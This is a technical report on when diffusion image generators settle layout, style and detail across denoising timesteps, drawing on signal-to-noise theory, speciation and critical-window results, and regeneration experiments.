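# When Diffusion Models Decide What an Image Contains: Denoising Timestep as an Axis of Concept Localization

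## How a diffusion model makes an image, and what it means for a property to be decided at a step

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise. It starts with an array of random numbers and removes the noise over many small steps, usually following a text prompt, until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used families of image generators, work this way.

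Because the picture forms gradually, its properties may settle at different steps. A dog's position in a field might settle while its fur is still a blur. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes generation as refining coarse structures into fine details. A more specific version, common in the research literature, is that layout and objects come early while detail and style come late. Testing that version takes some care, because "decided at a step" can mean several things.

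### Adding noise and removing it

Take a clean image x_0, which to a computer is an array of numbers, and an array ε of the same size filled with independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The noisy image at timestep t is a weighted mix of the two:

x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t ε

The timestep t indexes the noise level. At t = 0 the image is clean, and at the largest t it is almost entirely noise. The noise schedule is the rule that sets a_t and s_t for every t. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which showed that such models could produce high-quality pictures, used 1,000 timesteps and a schedule in which a_t² + s_t² = 1.

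Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Diffusion Models*, described the noise level with a single number, the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR(t) = a_t² / s_t²

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1 means that the image and the noise have equal weights. At t = 500, the nominal halfway point, the SNR is about 0.09 under the schedule of Ho and colleagues but 1 under other schedules. This is one reason to suspect that SNR is a better measure of progress through denoising than the step number.

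To train the network, engineers pick an image, a random timestep t and fresh noise ε, mix the image and noise using the equation above, and give the network the result, x_t, along with t. The network predicts the noise, and the training loss is the squared difference between its prediction, ε̂, and ε. The same network learns all the noise levels. Nothing in this procedure assigns layout to one timestep and texture to another, so any such division has to come from the images and the arithmetic.

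Generation, or sampling, runs the other way, starting from pure noise at the largest t. At each step, the network predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts a fraction of that prediction, and t drops a little. The sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise after each subtraction, and it calls the network 1,000 times. Later samplers skip most of the timesteps. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) compares several generators, using 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 40 for its relative SDXL, both from t = 1000 to t = 0. After ten steps, Stable Diffusion 2.1 is at t = 800 and SDXL is at t = 750. Some samplers, such as the widely used DDIM, add no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the finished image.

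### The clean-image estimate

Once the network has predicted the noise, rearranging the noising equation gives a guess at the finished image, available at every step:

x̂_0 = (x_t − s_t ε̂) / a_t

This clean-image estimate is the most common way to inspect an unfinished generation, and it is easy to misread. An ideal denoiser returns the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t, weighted by how probable each one is, rather than a single plausible image (*Posterior Matching Distillation*, 2026). At high noise, many different clean images could have produced the same x_t (*Guidance as Variance Matching*, 2026). If half of the probable ones show a sitting cat and half a standing cat, the average is a blur with traces of both.

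As noise falls, fewer candidate images fit the noisy input, so their average sharpens. *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) gives this explanation for why finer structure emerges in the estimates as SNR rises. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2020 on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, where large-scale features appeared first and details last. This pattern describes the order in which features appear in the estimates. If a whisker is missing from an estimate, the denoiser cannot yet predict where it goes, but under a deterministic sampler the starting noise has already determined its place in the finished picture.

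### Compressed images, network designs and the prompt

Nearly all large image generators now run diffusion on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026). Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder that compresses an image with a decoder that restores it, and then ran the whole diffusion process on the latent. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses a setup in which a color image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position. Compression complicates questions about timing because the encoder removes the finest, barely perceptible detail and the decoder puts it back after the last denoising step, so some "late" detail is not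 added at any timestep.

The denoiser itself comes in two main designs. The older one is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its representation of the image through several resolutions and then expands it again. In the first version of Stable Diffusion the grid goes from 64 by 64 down to 8 by 8 and back. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues compute a query Q at each image position, and a key K and a value V for each piece of the prompt. The layer then returns

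softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. In words, each image position takes in a weighted blend of the prompt, with the largest weights on the pieces whose keys best match its query.

Peebles and Xie introduced the newer design, the diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token, as a language model does with a piece of a word, and passes all the tokens through a stack of uniform blocks. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that transformers have replaced the U-Net in advanced models. Some diffusion transformers, such as PixArt-α, keep cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), instead joins text and image tokens in one sequence. Information can then flow both ways between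 text and image, so the representation of the prompt also changes from layer to layer.

Stable Diffusion 3 also uses rectified flow, a training scheme in which the noisy image lies on a straight line between image and noise:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, with t between 0 and 1

The network predicts the direction of that line, ε − x_0, and the clean-image estimate is x_t minus t times the prediction. The SNR is ((1 − t)/t)², which is 81 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and about 0.012 at t = 0.9. *Guidance as Variance Matching* points out that dividing x_t by 1 − t turns this scheme into an ordinary diffusion process with noise level t/(1 − t). The same questions about timing therefore apply to both.

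A last ingredient, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without its condition, by dropping the condition at random during training. At each sampling step they ran the network both ways and exaggerated the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε̂(x_t, c) − w ε̂(x_t)

Here c is the prompt (in their experiments, an image category) and w sets the strength of guidance, with w = 0 meaning no guidance. Raising w gives cleaner images but less variety among them. Peebles and Xie write the same rule with a scale equal to 1 + w, so their "guidance scale" of 1 means no guidance. Guidance matters for timing in two ways. It acts at every step, so an experimenter can change the prompt or the strength partway through. It also pushes the clean-image estimate away from the plain average described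 above, toward images that fit the prompt unusually well.

### Two automatic scores

Studies of timing often report FID and CLIP score. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are, using their means and covariances. A lower FID is better. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, warn that FID is sensitive to image preprocessing, and Peebles and Xie say the same of small implementation details. CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, with higher scores indicating a better fit. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

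CLIP score and FID can disagree badly. Esser and colleagues compared dozens of training variants, and on the ImageNet photo collection one version of rectified flow scored 0.247 on CLIP and 49.7 on FID. Another had a better CLIP score, 0.254, but a far worse FID, 114.3. Neither metric directly measures layout or style. If FID changes when a study treats some timesteps differently, the result shows that those timesteps matter, but not which properties of the image they affect.

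### Which way the timesteps run

Researchers number timesteps in opposite directions. In Ho's 2020 paper, the largest t is pure noise and t decreases during sampling. In the sampling procedure he later published with Salimans, t = 1 is pure noise and t increases. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) puts the clean image at t = 1, while Esser and colleagues put noise there.

Words like "early" are as unreliable as timestep numbers. Choi and colleagues use "early steps of the diffusion process" to mean the steps with the least noise, because they follow the forward process, which adds noise to the image. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that layout and the outlines of large objects stabilize inside the network by t = 0.2 to 0.3. Its t counts up from noise, so this happens near the start of generation, but a reader used to the other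 convention would think it happens near the end.

In this report, t runs from high to low during generation, whatever convention the original paper uses. "Early" means early in generation, when t is large and the image is mostly noise, and "late" means the low-noise end.

### Readable, steerable, locked in

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a cat", which doesn't specify a posture, and a particular starting noise leads to a sitting cat. At which denoising step was the sitting posture decided?

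One answer is that a property is decided at a step if it is readable then, meaning that someone can predict it from the noisy image or from the network's activations (the numbers passing between its layers). Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. For example, a probe might predict the posture correctly 95% of the time by step 6 of 50.

Another answer is based on control. A property is steerable at a step if some intervention there, such as a new prompt or a direct edit to the activations, can still change it in the finished image.

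The third, narrower answer is that a property is locked in at a step if changing the prompt from that step on no longer changes the property. Prompt switching tests this by generating an image with one prompt up to a chosen step and another after it.

These can come apart. If the experimenter switches to "a photo of a standing cat" at step 6 and the finished cat stands, then the posture was readable and not yet locked in. The probe had forecast where the process was heading if nobody interfered, which is no evidence that it could not go elsewhere. Suppose the same switch at step 20 leaves the cat sitting. The posture is now locked in, but someone who edits the activations directly might still get the cat onto its feet, and in that case it remains steerable. (The step numbers are invented.)

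Whether a property is readable at a given step also depends on the method used to read it. Under a deterministic sampler, anyone with the starting noise, the prompt and the model can predict the posture before the first step by running the sampler to the end. Readability is therefore informative only when the method is weak, such as a linear probe, because success then shows that the information is already in a simple form.

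In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) generated images in 15 steps with the first version of Stable Diffusion and trained linear probes to outline the main object from the model's activations. The probes could do this at the second step, when the decoded image still looked like static. The researchers then edited the activations to shift the probe's outline by 90 to 120 pixels, in images 512 pixels wide, and the object in the finished image tended to move with it. Edits over the first five steps worked, continuing them for longer added almost nothing, and edits confined to later steps could not effectively move the object. The object's position therefore seems to have remained changeable for a while after the probes could detect it, but this is not certain because the successful edits also covered the first two steps.

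Newer models show the same early readability. *CAST* (2026) used CLIP to compare the clean-image estimate with the prompt at every step. The match improved steeply and then levelled off, about 11% of the way through generation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimates showed the main layout. *CAST* presents this as the point where image structure is "established", but the measurement shows only that the structure is readable. Switching the prompt at that point might still change it.

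The step at which a concept locks in also depends on whether the experimenter is adding or removing it. Sammani and colleagues found that switching to a prompt without a concept tends to stop removing it considerably earlier in generation than switching to a prompt with a concept stops adding it. A statement such as "the cat's hat locks in at step 20" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the hat was being added or removed.

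### What the noisy image carries and what the network computes

A further distinction, which applies alongside the other three, is between what can be recognized in the noisy image at a given step and what the network computes from it. A viewer or another program may recognize very little in the image while the network already computes a good deal. Chen and colleagues measured this gap at step 5 of 15. They used a probe to predict the object's outline and scored the prediction by its overlap with the outline in the finished picture, where 1 is a perfect match. The probe scored 0.84 from the denoiser's activations, about as good as its final 0.85, but 0.15 from the activations of the autoencoder given the same unfinished latent. The autoencoder's score rose to 0.71 only when the latent was clean.

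The denoiser receives only the noisy latent, the timestep and the prompt. Unlike the autoencoder, it was trained on noisy inputs. It has also learned what pictures usually look like, so it can turn a faint hint in the latent into a definite object. The score of 0.15 therefore partly reflects the autoencoder's limited ability to decode noisy latents, and it does not prove that the latent held almost nothing. For the same reason, calculating how much of an image survives a given amount of noise is not enough to establish what a trained network does at that noise level, which requires examining the network itself.

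### The claim under test

Recent papers treat the common claim as settled background, but their wordings do not quite agree. *Realiz3D* (2026) says early timesteps mainly establish low-frequency structure, meaning the gradual changes in brightness and color across the image, and later ones determine high-frequency detail. *Erase but Preserve* (2026), on removing copyrighted characters from a model's output, says structure and outlines form first and "semantic details" later. *CAST*, by contrast, places "semantic structure" at the start.

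Style fits the frequency account poorly. A watercolor differs from a photograph in fine details, such as paper grain and brush marks, but also in coarser features, such as its palette and flat areas of color. Sammani and colleagues tested five generators and found broadly the same order in each. Style was among the earliest properties to be decided, along with weather, season and time of day, while small items such as accessories were decided later. *TRACE* (2026), a method for repainting an existing picture in a new style, starts from a fairly high noise level because very late steps can change the style only to a limited extent.

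## What theory predicts about the order in which features are decided

Two short calculations account for most of what theorists have found about when features are decided. The first concerns spatial frequency and supports the idea that coarse structure is decided before detail. The second concerns the choice between distinct alternatives, such as whether a cat sits or stands, and its timing depends on how much of the image the choice changes, regardless of whether the change is coarse or fine. The two calculations give the same prediction for layout but can give different ones for style.

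### Coarse patterns rise above the noise first

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Let f be a wave's frequency, the number of cycles that fit across the picture. In photographs, the power of these waves (their squared strength) falls roughly as 1/f², so a wave with ten times as many cycles has about a hundredth of the power. The noise has the same average power at every frequency. In the noisy image x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t ε, the ratio of image power to noise power at frequency f is therefore

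q = K · SNR / f²

where K is a constant that depends on the size and contrast of the picture. A wave rises above the noise when q passes 1, at f = √(K · SNR). A hundredfold rise in SNR thus brings out detail ten times finer.

For a grayscale picture 512 pixels wide, with pixel values scaled to a variance of 1, K is roughly 80². At an SNR of 0.01, waves with up to 8 cycles across the picture are stronger than the noise. Each cycle is at least 64 pixels long, which is enough to show a horizon or the bulk of a dog. At an SNR of 1, the limit is 80 cycles of about 6 pixels each, which is fine enough to show fur. At an SNR of 0.0001, even a wave with one cycle across the picture is weaker than the noise.

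This process is gradual. If the waves were independent and normally distributed, an ideal denoiser would keep a fraction q/(1 + q) of each one. This fraction is half at the crossing point, 80% at half that frequency and 20% at twice that frequency. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that working scale by scale may be one reason diffusion models outperform older generators that made an image in a single pass.

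But the waves in real images are not independent. A sharp edge consists of waves of many frequencies that line up in one place, and a cat differs from a dog at all of these frequencies. The frequency argument gives the noise level at which each wave becomes distinguishable from the noise, but not the noise level at which it is settled that the image will show a cat.

### Choosing between two alternatives

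Suppose that the data contain only two images, m and −m, and that both are equally common. (Any pair takes this form after someone subtracts their average.) For a clean image x_0, the probability density of x_t is proportional to exp(−|x_t − a x_0|² / 2s²). Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two cases cancels most terms and leaves

log-odds of m = 2a⟨m, x_t⟩ / s²

Here ⟨m, x_t⟩ means multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results. If the true image is m, then x_t = a m + s ε, and the log-odds become

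2 · SNR · |m|² + 2 · √SNR · |m| · z

where |m|² is the sum of the squared pixel values of m, and z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first term is the evidence and the second is luck. Their balance depends only on SNR · |m|². When that product is 0.01, an ideal observer guesses the right image 54% of the time. At 1 the figure is 84%, and at 9 it is 99.9%. The choice therefore falls near SNR = 1/|m|².

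An ideal sampler that adds fresh noise at every step finishes at m with exactly the probability that these log-odds imply. Under a deterministic sampler, the sign of ⟨m, x_t⟩ never changes, so the starting noise determines the outcome, but the clean-image estimate typically stays a blend until the SNR approaches 1/|m|².

If a 30 by 30 patch is either light or dark, with all 900 pixel values one unit above or below their midpoints, then |m|² is 900 and the choice is decided near an SNR of 0.001. A feature that moves a single pixel value by one unit is decided only near an SNR of 1. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, these SNRs occur at about t = 820 and t = 260 out of 1,000. Each decision is gradual. For the patch, the observer's accuracy reaches 84% at t = 820 but 99.9% only at about t = 675.

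Frequency does not appear in this formula. A checkerboard of 900 alternating pixels has the same |m|² as a flat patch of 900 pixels, so an ideal denoiser given the two options can distinguish the checkerboard from its negative as early as it can distinguish the flat patch from its negative. The frequency argument would place the checkerboard late, but its assumptions don't hold here. Fine waves in photographs usually come late because they are weak and unpredictable, whereas this checkerboard is strong and fixed.

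By this reasoning, different parts of a style can be decided at different times. In a watercolor style, the palette can settle early and the paper grain late. A change of palette shifts many pixel values together, which makes |m|² large and the choice early, provided that the change is large compared with the ordinary variation between pictures. Paper grain is harder to detect because its exact pattern differs from one sheet to the next, so there is no fixed m to look for. An observer can only notice that the pixels vary more than they otherwise would. If grain adds independent variation with variance τ² to each of N pixels, the average log-odds reach 2, their value at SNR = 1/|m|² in the earlier example, when the SNR is roughly √(8/N) / τ². For strong grain (τ = 1) on 900 pixels, this is about 0.1, compared with 0.001 for a fixed pattern of the same strength. For faint grain (τ = 0.1) across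 a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, it is about 0.5.

### Symmetry breaking and speciation

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, treated the choice between two alternatives as spontaneous symmetry breaking, the physical process in which a balanced system tips to one side. Their simplest dataset has two values, 1 and −1, and they assume a perfect denoiser. The sampler then moves like a ball on a landscape that changes shape as the noise falls. At first there is a single valley centered on 0, and random pushes to either side fade away. When the image weight a reaches √(√2 − 1), about 0.64, the center turns into a hill with a valley on each side. Random pushes around this moment largely determine whether the sample ends up at 1 or −1. The SNR at that point is 0.71, close to the 1 that the log-odds calculation gives for the same data.

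Raya and Ambrogioni proved that, for any finite set of images with zero mean and equal norms, the center must become unstable at some point. They could calculate the exact time only for very simple datasets. To look for the change in trained networks, they started generation late on five datasets of small images. They fed in plain Gaussian noise at a timestep where the network would normally receive a partly formed image. As they moved the start later, FID stayed roughly level up to a threshold, then worsened sharply.

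They then replaced the plain noise with Gaussian noise that matched the mean and covariance of the noised training images. On faces 64 pixels wide, generated in five steps, this improved the late start's FID from 48.4 to 31.2. A Gaussian can therefore replace the early part of generation. This does not show that layout is absent before the threshold, because a sample from that Gaussian already contains smooth areas of light and dark. The researchers also found that the landscape between pairs of generated images split into two valleys much later than the FID threshold. They took this as a sign that real datasets involve several splits at different times.

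Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, gave the split a name, speciation, and a formula for its timing. They assume a perfect denoiser, images with many pixels, and data that fall into two very different classes. On their clock, a_t = e^(−t) and s_t² = 1 − e^(−2t). Let Λ be the variance of the data along the direction in which the images differ most, which is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The speciation time t_S is then the solution of

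Λ e^(−2t_S) = 1

This corresponds to an SNR of 1/(Λ − 1), or about 1/Λ when Λ is large. For the two images m and −m, Λ equals |m|², so the formula agrees with the log-odds calculation. Setting the right-hand side to exactly 1 is a convention, as Biroli and colleagues point out, so t_S marks only the approximate middle of a gradual change.

The formula predicts the speciation time from the training images alone. To test it, Biroli and colleagues trained U-Nets on five datasets with two classes each, ran generation to a chosen t, copied the noisy image, and finished both copies with independent noise. They then used a classifier to check whether the two finished images belonged to the same class. The share of matching pairs rose from about half when the image was copied well before the predicted speciation time to nearly all when it was copied well after. When they rescaled time by the predicted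 value, the curves of this share looked much alike for the five datasets.

For pandas and seashores at 16 by 16 pixels, Λ was 3.05, which puts speciation at an SNR of 0.49. At 32 by 32 pixels, Λ was 12.11 and the SNR was 0.09, an early hint that the right noise schedule depends on resolution. This is good evidence that the theory applies to trained networks, although pandas and seashores are easy to tell apart and each network had only two classes to learn.

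Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, extended the calculation to many classes with variation inside each. For two classes they define

λ = (distance between the two noisy class averages)² / (variance per pixel)

and show that the log-odds have mean λ/2 and variance λ. For m and −m, λ is 4 · SNR · |m|², which reproduces the earlier result. Variation within the classes adds to the variance in the denominator and so delays the choice. Most of the uncertainty about the class disappears while λ is of order 1. Handke and colleagues also estimated this uncertainty in two trained models, EDM2-XS and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and used it to pick out the noise levels at which particular classes take shape.

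Their analysis also shows that how sudden speciation looks depends on the noise process and how time is measured. In the time variable used by Biroli and colleagues, speciation becomes an instantaneous jump as image size increases, because the window keeps its width while t_S grows. Under another common noise process, the jump never sharpens. Measured in SNR, the window has the same width for images of any size. In the two-image example, going from 84% to 99.9% accuracy always takes a ninefold increase in SNR.

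### Critical windows

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, set out to prove such results rigorously. In their thought experiment, one adds noise to a picture of a brown cat and then denoises it with the full model. The result is still a brown cat if the noise is low, and may be anything if it is high. In between, there can be a range of noise levels at which the result is a cat of any color, because noisy pictures of brown cats have become indistinguishable from noisy pictures of cats in general but still barely overlap with noisy pictures of other things. Generation runs from high noise to low, so it fixes the cat first and its color later. A critical window is the narrow range of noise levels in which one such feature is fixed.

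The proof assumes a perfect denoiser and data made up of clusters, each with a single smooth peak (technically, a strongly log-concave distribution). Leaving aside constants and smaller terms, the choice between clusters a distance D apart falls near an SNR of 1/D². Li and Chen illustrate this with four clusters, centered at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. The left and right pairs are 29,800 apart, so the choice between them falls near an SNR of 10⁻⁹. The two clusters within each pair are 200 apart, so the choice between them falls near 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. For clusters nested inside larger clusters, Li and Chen proved that the model makes a sequence of such choices, from the widest separation to the narrowest. "Coarse" in this theorem means far apart in the space where diffusion runs. For Stable Diffusion, that is the latent space, where images that are far apart need not look very different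 to a person.

In an experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, researchers added noise to 250 generated pictures of cars, up to various points on a 500-step scale. They then denoised the pictures and used CLIP to check whether each car kept its background, size and color category. Agreement on background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490, and agreement on size fell by 15% between 470 and 490. Color agreement fell less sharply, between 450 and 470. Since higher steps mean more noise, the model seems to settle background and size before color. In 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, the person's apparent gender survived in over 80% of cases when noise was added up to step 80, but in only about half at step 84.

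Li and Chen call these experiments preliminary. They used one prompt per experiment, and the car prompt specified a brightly colored car against a black and white background. Color also fits the theorem poorly, because the theorem requires clearly separated groups. As they note, an orange car should turn red or yellow at lower noise levels than it turns purple, so color may have no single window.

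Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, found a much shorter proof that needs no assumption about the shape of the data. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that at some noise level, noisy brown cats are within ε of noisy cats in general, while noisy cats are at least 1 − ε² away from everything else. Noising and denoising a brown cat then gives a distribution within

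ε (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

of ordinary cats, where W is the ratio of non-cats to cats in the data. The proof has two steps. If two sets of noisy images are nearly the same, running one denoiser on both cannot pull them apart. And if noisy cats hardly overlap with anything else, the full denoiser treats them almost as a denoiser for cats alone would.

The bound depends on how common the feature is, but not on the number of pixels. With ε = 0.01 and equal numbers of cats and non-cats, it is 0.017. If cats make up 1% of the data, it rises to 0.71, which guarantees very little. For two Gaussian clusters centered at μ and −μ, the window lies around an SNR of 1/|μ|², as before. However, the guaranteed limits are loose, differing several thousandfold in SNR at ε = 0.1, so the theorem is better at locating a window than at showing that it is narrow. Li and colleagues tested their theory on language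 models but not on image generators.

### Patterns and hierarchies

For a perfect denoiser with two images, the direction in which the balance breaks is m itself, whatever m looks like. Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, argues that a convolutional network cannot generally behave this way. Each output pixel depends on a limited neighborhood, and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the image. Near the balanced starting state, these two constraints turn the possible directions of growth into waves. For data in which every image and its negative are equally common, a slowly varying wave with spatial frequency k grows at a rate of about

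−r(t) − κ(t) k²

with κ positive. As the noise falls, r drops through zero. The uniform wave (k = 0) becomes unstable first, and a band of slowly varying waves follows. Low frequencies lead here because of the network's design, which is a separate reason from the 1/f² power of photographs.

Ambrogioni tested the difference in simulation. A perfect denoiser for a striped pattern and its negative showed no special instability at low frequencies, but a denoiser restricted to local patches did. A small convolutional network trained on black and white pictures of clothing and EDM2, a much larger model trained on ImageNet, both behaved like the local denoiser. In both networks, low-frequency waves lost stability around the noise level at which coherent regions began to grow rapidly.

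A further experiment on EDM2 tested whether this noise level matters for the finished image. Ambrogioni applied classifier-free guidance in one short pulse, either at the estimated critical noise level or at a random one, and generated 40 images per condition for each of ten classes. The pulse at the critical level gave images that better matched their class in almost every case. Guidance therefore has more effect at this level than at a typical one, though some other level might have an even larger effect. Ambrogioni warns that the instabilities may look quite different in latent models such as Stable Diffusion.

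Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied data with clusters inside clusters at every scale, using an artificial random landscape in N dimensions and assuming a perfect denoiser. The sample settles into a broad branch, then into finer and finer ones, until a single cluster remains. All these choices happen at an SNR of order 1/N. The remaining denoising reduces the error within the chosen cluster without another sharp transition. In this model, even the finest choice between clusters comes before most of the refinement of individual pixels. They did not test the calculation on a trained network, but *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) reports related signs of hierarchy in images and text.

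The simplest equations describe a special case in which one valley splits evenly into two. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a new valley more typically opens to one side of an existing one, and that speciation does not require classes with different averages. A rare option can then appear late, as an alternative to a common one.

### What an ideal denoiser leaves out

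Most of these calculations assume a perfect denoiser. Biroli and colleagues showed that a denoiser that is perfect for its finite training set ends up reproducing one of the training images. Useful generators avoid this because they are imperfect, but their imperfections may also change when some features are decided.

The theory also covers little of what happens inside the network. Two networks with identical outputs could compute a cat's posture in different layers, and the same log-odds would describe both. A critical window is a range of noise levels at which the outcome is sensitive. It does not identify where the network stores the concept or the first step at which any layer represents it.

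Prompts also matter, because each prompt defines a different distribution of images. If m has probability p under the prompt, the log-odds gain an extra term, ln(p / (1 − p)). A prompt that makes m almost certain therefore leaves little to decide. The same term roughly explains what happens when the prompt is switched partway through generation. Suppose generation has been heading toward m, and the experimenter switches to a prompt under which m has a probability of only 1%. The new prompt contributes −4.6 to the log-odds, while the evidence already in the image contributes an average of 2 · SNR · |m|². On average, the evidence outweighs the new prompt once SNR · |m|² exceeds 2.3. An observer could already guess the outcome with 84% accuracy when that product was 1, so the feature becomes readable while switching the prompt can still change it.

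This also suggests why Sammani and colleagues found that removing a concept stops working earlier than adding one. A prompt that fails to mention a hat still allows hats. If 5% of the pictures that fit it contain one, a hat that is already forming survives the switch once SNR · |m|² passes about 1.5. A prompt that asks for a hat is stricter. If only 0.1% of matching pictures lack one, the switch can still add a hat until the product reaches about 3.5. (The percentages are invented.)

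## Experiments that noise an image part of the way and regenerate it

Theorists mostly assume a perfect denoiser. The regeneration test, which some researchers call a forward-backward experiment or a U-turn, shows what a trained one does:

1. Take a finished image, x_0.
2. Choose a timestep t and mix in fresh noise, using the noising equation, to get x_t.
3. Give x_t to the sampler as if it were a half-finished generation, and run the remaining steps down to t = 0.
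4. Compare the new image with the original.

Repeating this with many images and values of t shows how much noise each property can withstand. With very little noise, the regenerated image keeps nearly everything from the original. At the largest t, nothing of the original is left, so any resemblance is a coincidence. The properties that withstand the most noise should be the first to settle during generation. Li and Chen's experiments on cars and laboratory technicians rely on this reasoning.

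### The first version, on faces

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test in 2020. They generated a face 256 pixels wide, saved the noisy image at t = 1000, 750, 500 and 250, and finished several copies from each saved point with different random noise. Copies that split at t = 1000 differed greatly, while those that split at lower t shared attributes such as gender, hair color, eyewear, pose and facial expression. Ho and colleagues concluded that the noisy image already encodes these attributes at t = 750, even though the SNR there is only about 0.003 and a viewer sees static.

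For a perfect denoiser, splitting a generation is equivalent to noising and regenerating a finished image, because either way the experimenter compares two clean images that share the same x_t and are otherwise independent. With a trained network, the results can differ because a half-finished generation may not quite match a noised photograph.

Ho and colleagues also took two real photographs of faces, noised both to t = 500, blended the noisy versions and denoised the blend. Pose, skin tone, hairstyle, expression and background varied smoothly as they changed the proportions of the blend, but eyewear did not. That fits the theory of choices between alternatives, since a face either has glasses or doesn't.

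From looking at example pictures, they concluded that a small t preserves everything except fine details, while a large t preserves only large-scale features. The claim about large t has not held up well.

### What survival does and doesn't establish

If a property reliably survives regeneration from some noise level, it is readable in the sense that the noisy image contains enough information to recover it and the denoiser uses that information. The survival rate needs to be compared with a baseline, because a common property will often reappear by chance. For example, if technicians keep their apparent gender in half of the regenerated images, the noisy images may have preserved no information about gender.

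The test does not show what a prompt can still change. The face and ImageNet models in this section take no prompt, and Li and Chen did not switch prompts to see whether a new one would take effect. According to the log-odds calculation, a new prompt can still remove a feature that an ideal observer could already identify, so a property can reliably survive regeneration and still change under a new prompt.

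Regeneration can also lose a detail that was already fixed in the original run, because the test adds fresh noise. Under a deterministic sampler, the original noise fixes every detail from the start, so losing a whisker at t = 300 does not show that its position was still undecided at that point in the original run.

### Three stages of signal-to-noise ratio

In 2022, Choi and colleagues tried to quantify the order. They first compared noisy images without regenerating them. They made two copies of one face photograph from the CelebA-HQ collection with independent noise, and one noisy copy of a second photograph. They measured the distances between copies with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a pretrained network. If the two copies of one face are much closer to each other than to the copy of the other face, the noisy images still have recognizable content.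 The gap between these distances, averaged over 200 such triplets, faded as the SNR fell from 1 to 0.01.

That measurement does not use a diffusion model. A denoiser trained on noise may still distinguish the noisy faces when LPIPS no longer can. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' probes found an outline in the denoiser long before the autoencoder showed one.

Choi and colleagues therefore also ran the regeneration test. When regeneration started from an SNR below 0.01, the new image shared only coarse attributes with the original, such as its overall color scheme. Between 0.01 and 1, it also shared the content that makes a picture recognizable, and above 1 it looked the same as the original. They named these ranges the coarse, content and clean-up stages. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the boundaries fall at about t = 675 and t = 260.

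The early survival of the color scheme is evidence against placing all of style late in denoising. The other boundaries are less precise than the stage names suggest. Choi and colleagues did not score layout, identity or texture separately, so "content" combines most of the properties one would want to distinguish. Their coarse stage is also hard to reconcile with the earlier faces, which shared gender, pose and expression when generated from t = 750, well inside that stage.

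The clean-up stage has better support. Ho and colleagues had calculated how much information each part of the process contributes for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The last 100 of the 1,000 timesteps accounted for 93% of the information but reduced the typical error in a pixel value only from 12 to 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, so most of the information in a picture describes differences that people barely see. This may also be why regenerated images look identical at an SNR of 1. By the frequency argument, waves shorter than about 6 pixels are still weaker than the noise at that point, so the model presumably replaces some of the finest texture without viewers noticing.

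### Reweighting the training loss

If the clean-up stage teaches the network little that matters, training should improve when that stage counts for less. Choi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the squared error at each timestep by

1 / (k + SNR(t))^γ

They set k to 1 and γ to 0.5 or 1. With γ = 1, the loss keeps 99% of its weight at an SNR of 0.01, half at an SNR of 1 and about 1% at an SNR of 100. Values of γ above 2 left visible noise in the pictures because the network hardly learned to remove it.

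FID improved on every dataset Choi and colleagues tried. On FFHQ, a set of about 70,000 face photographs, it fell from 7.86 to 6.92 with 1,000 sampling steps. On photographs of birds it fell from 10.26 to 6.32 with 250 steps, and on MetFaces, a set of about 1,000 faces from artworks, from 44.34 to 36.80. Networks trained with the standard loss also tended to produce pictures with shifted colors. They attribute this to the network using too much of its capacity on imperceptible detail and so failing to learn global color well.

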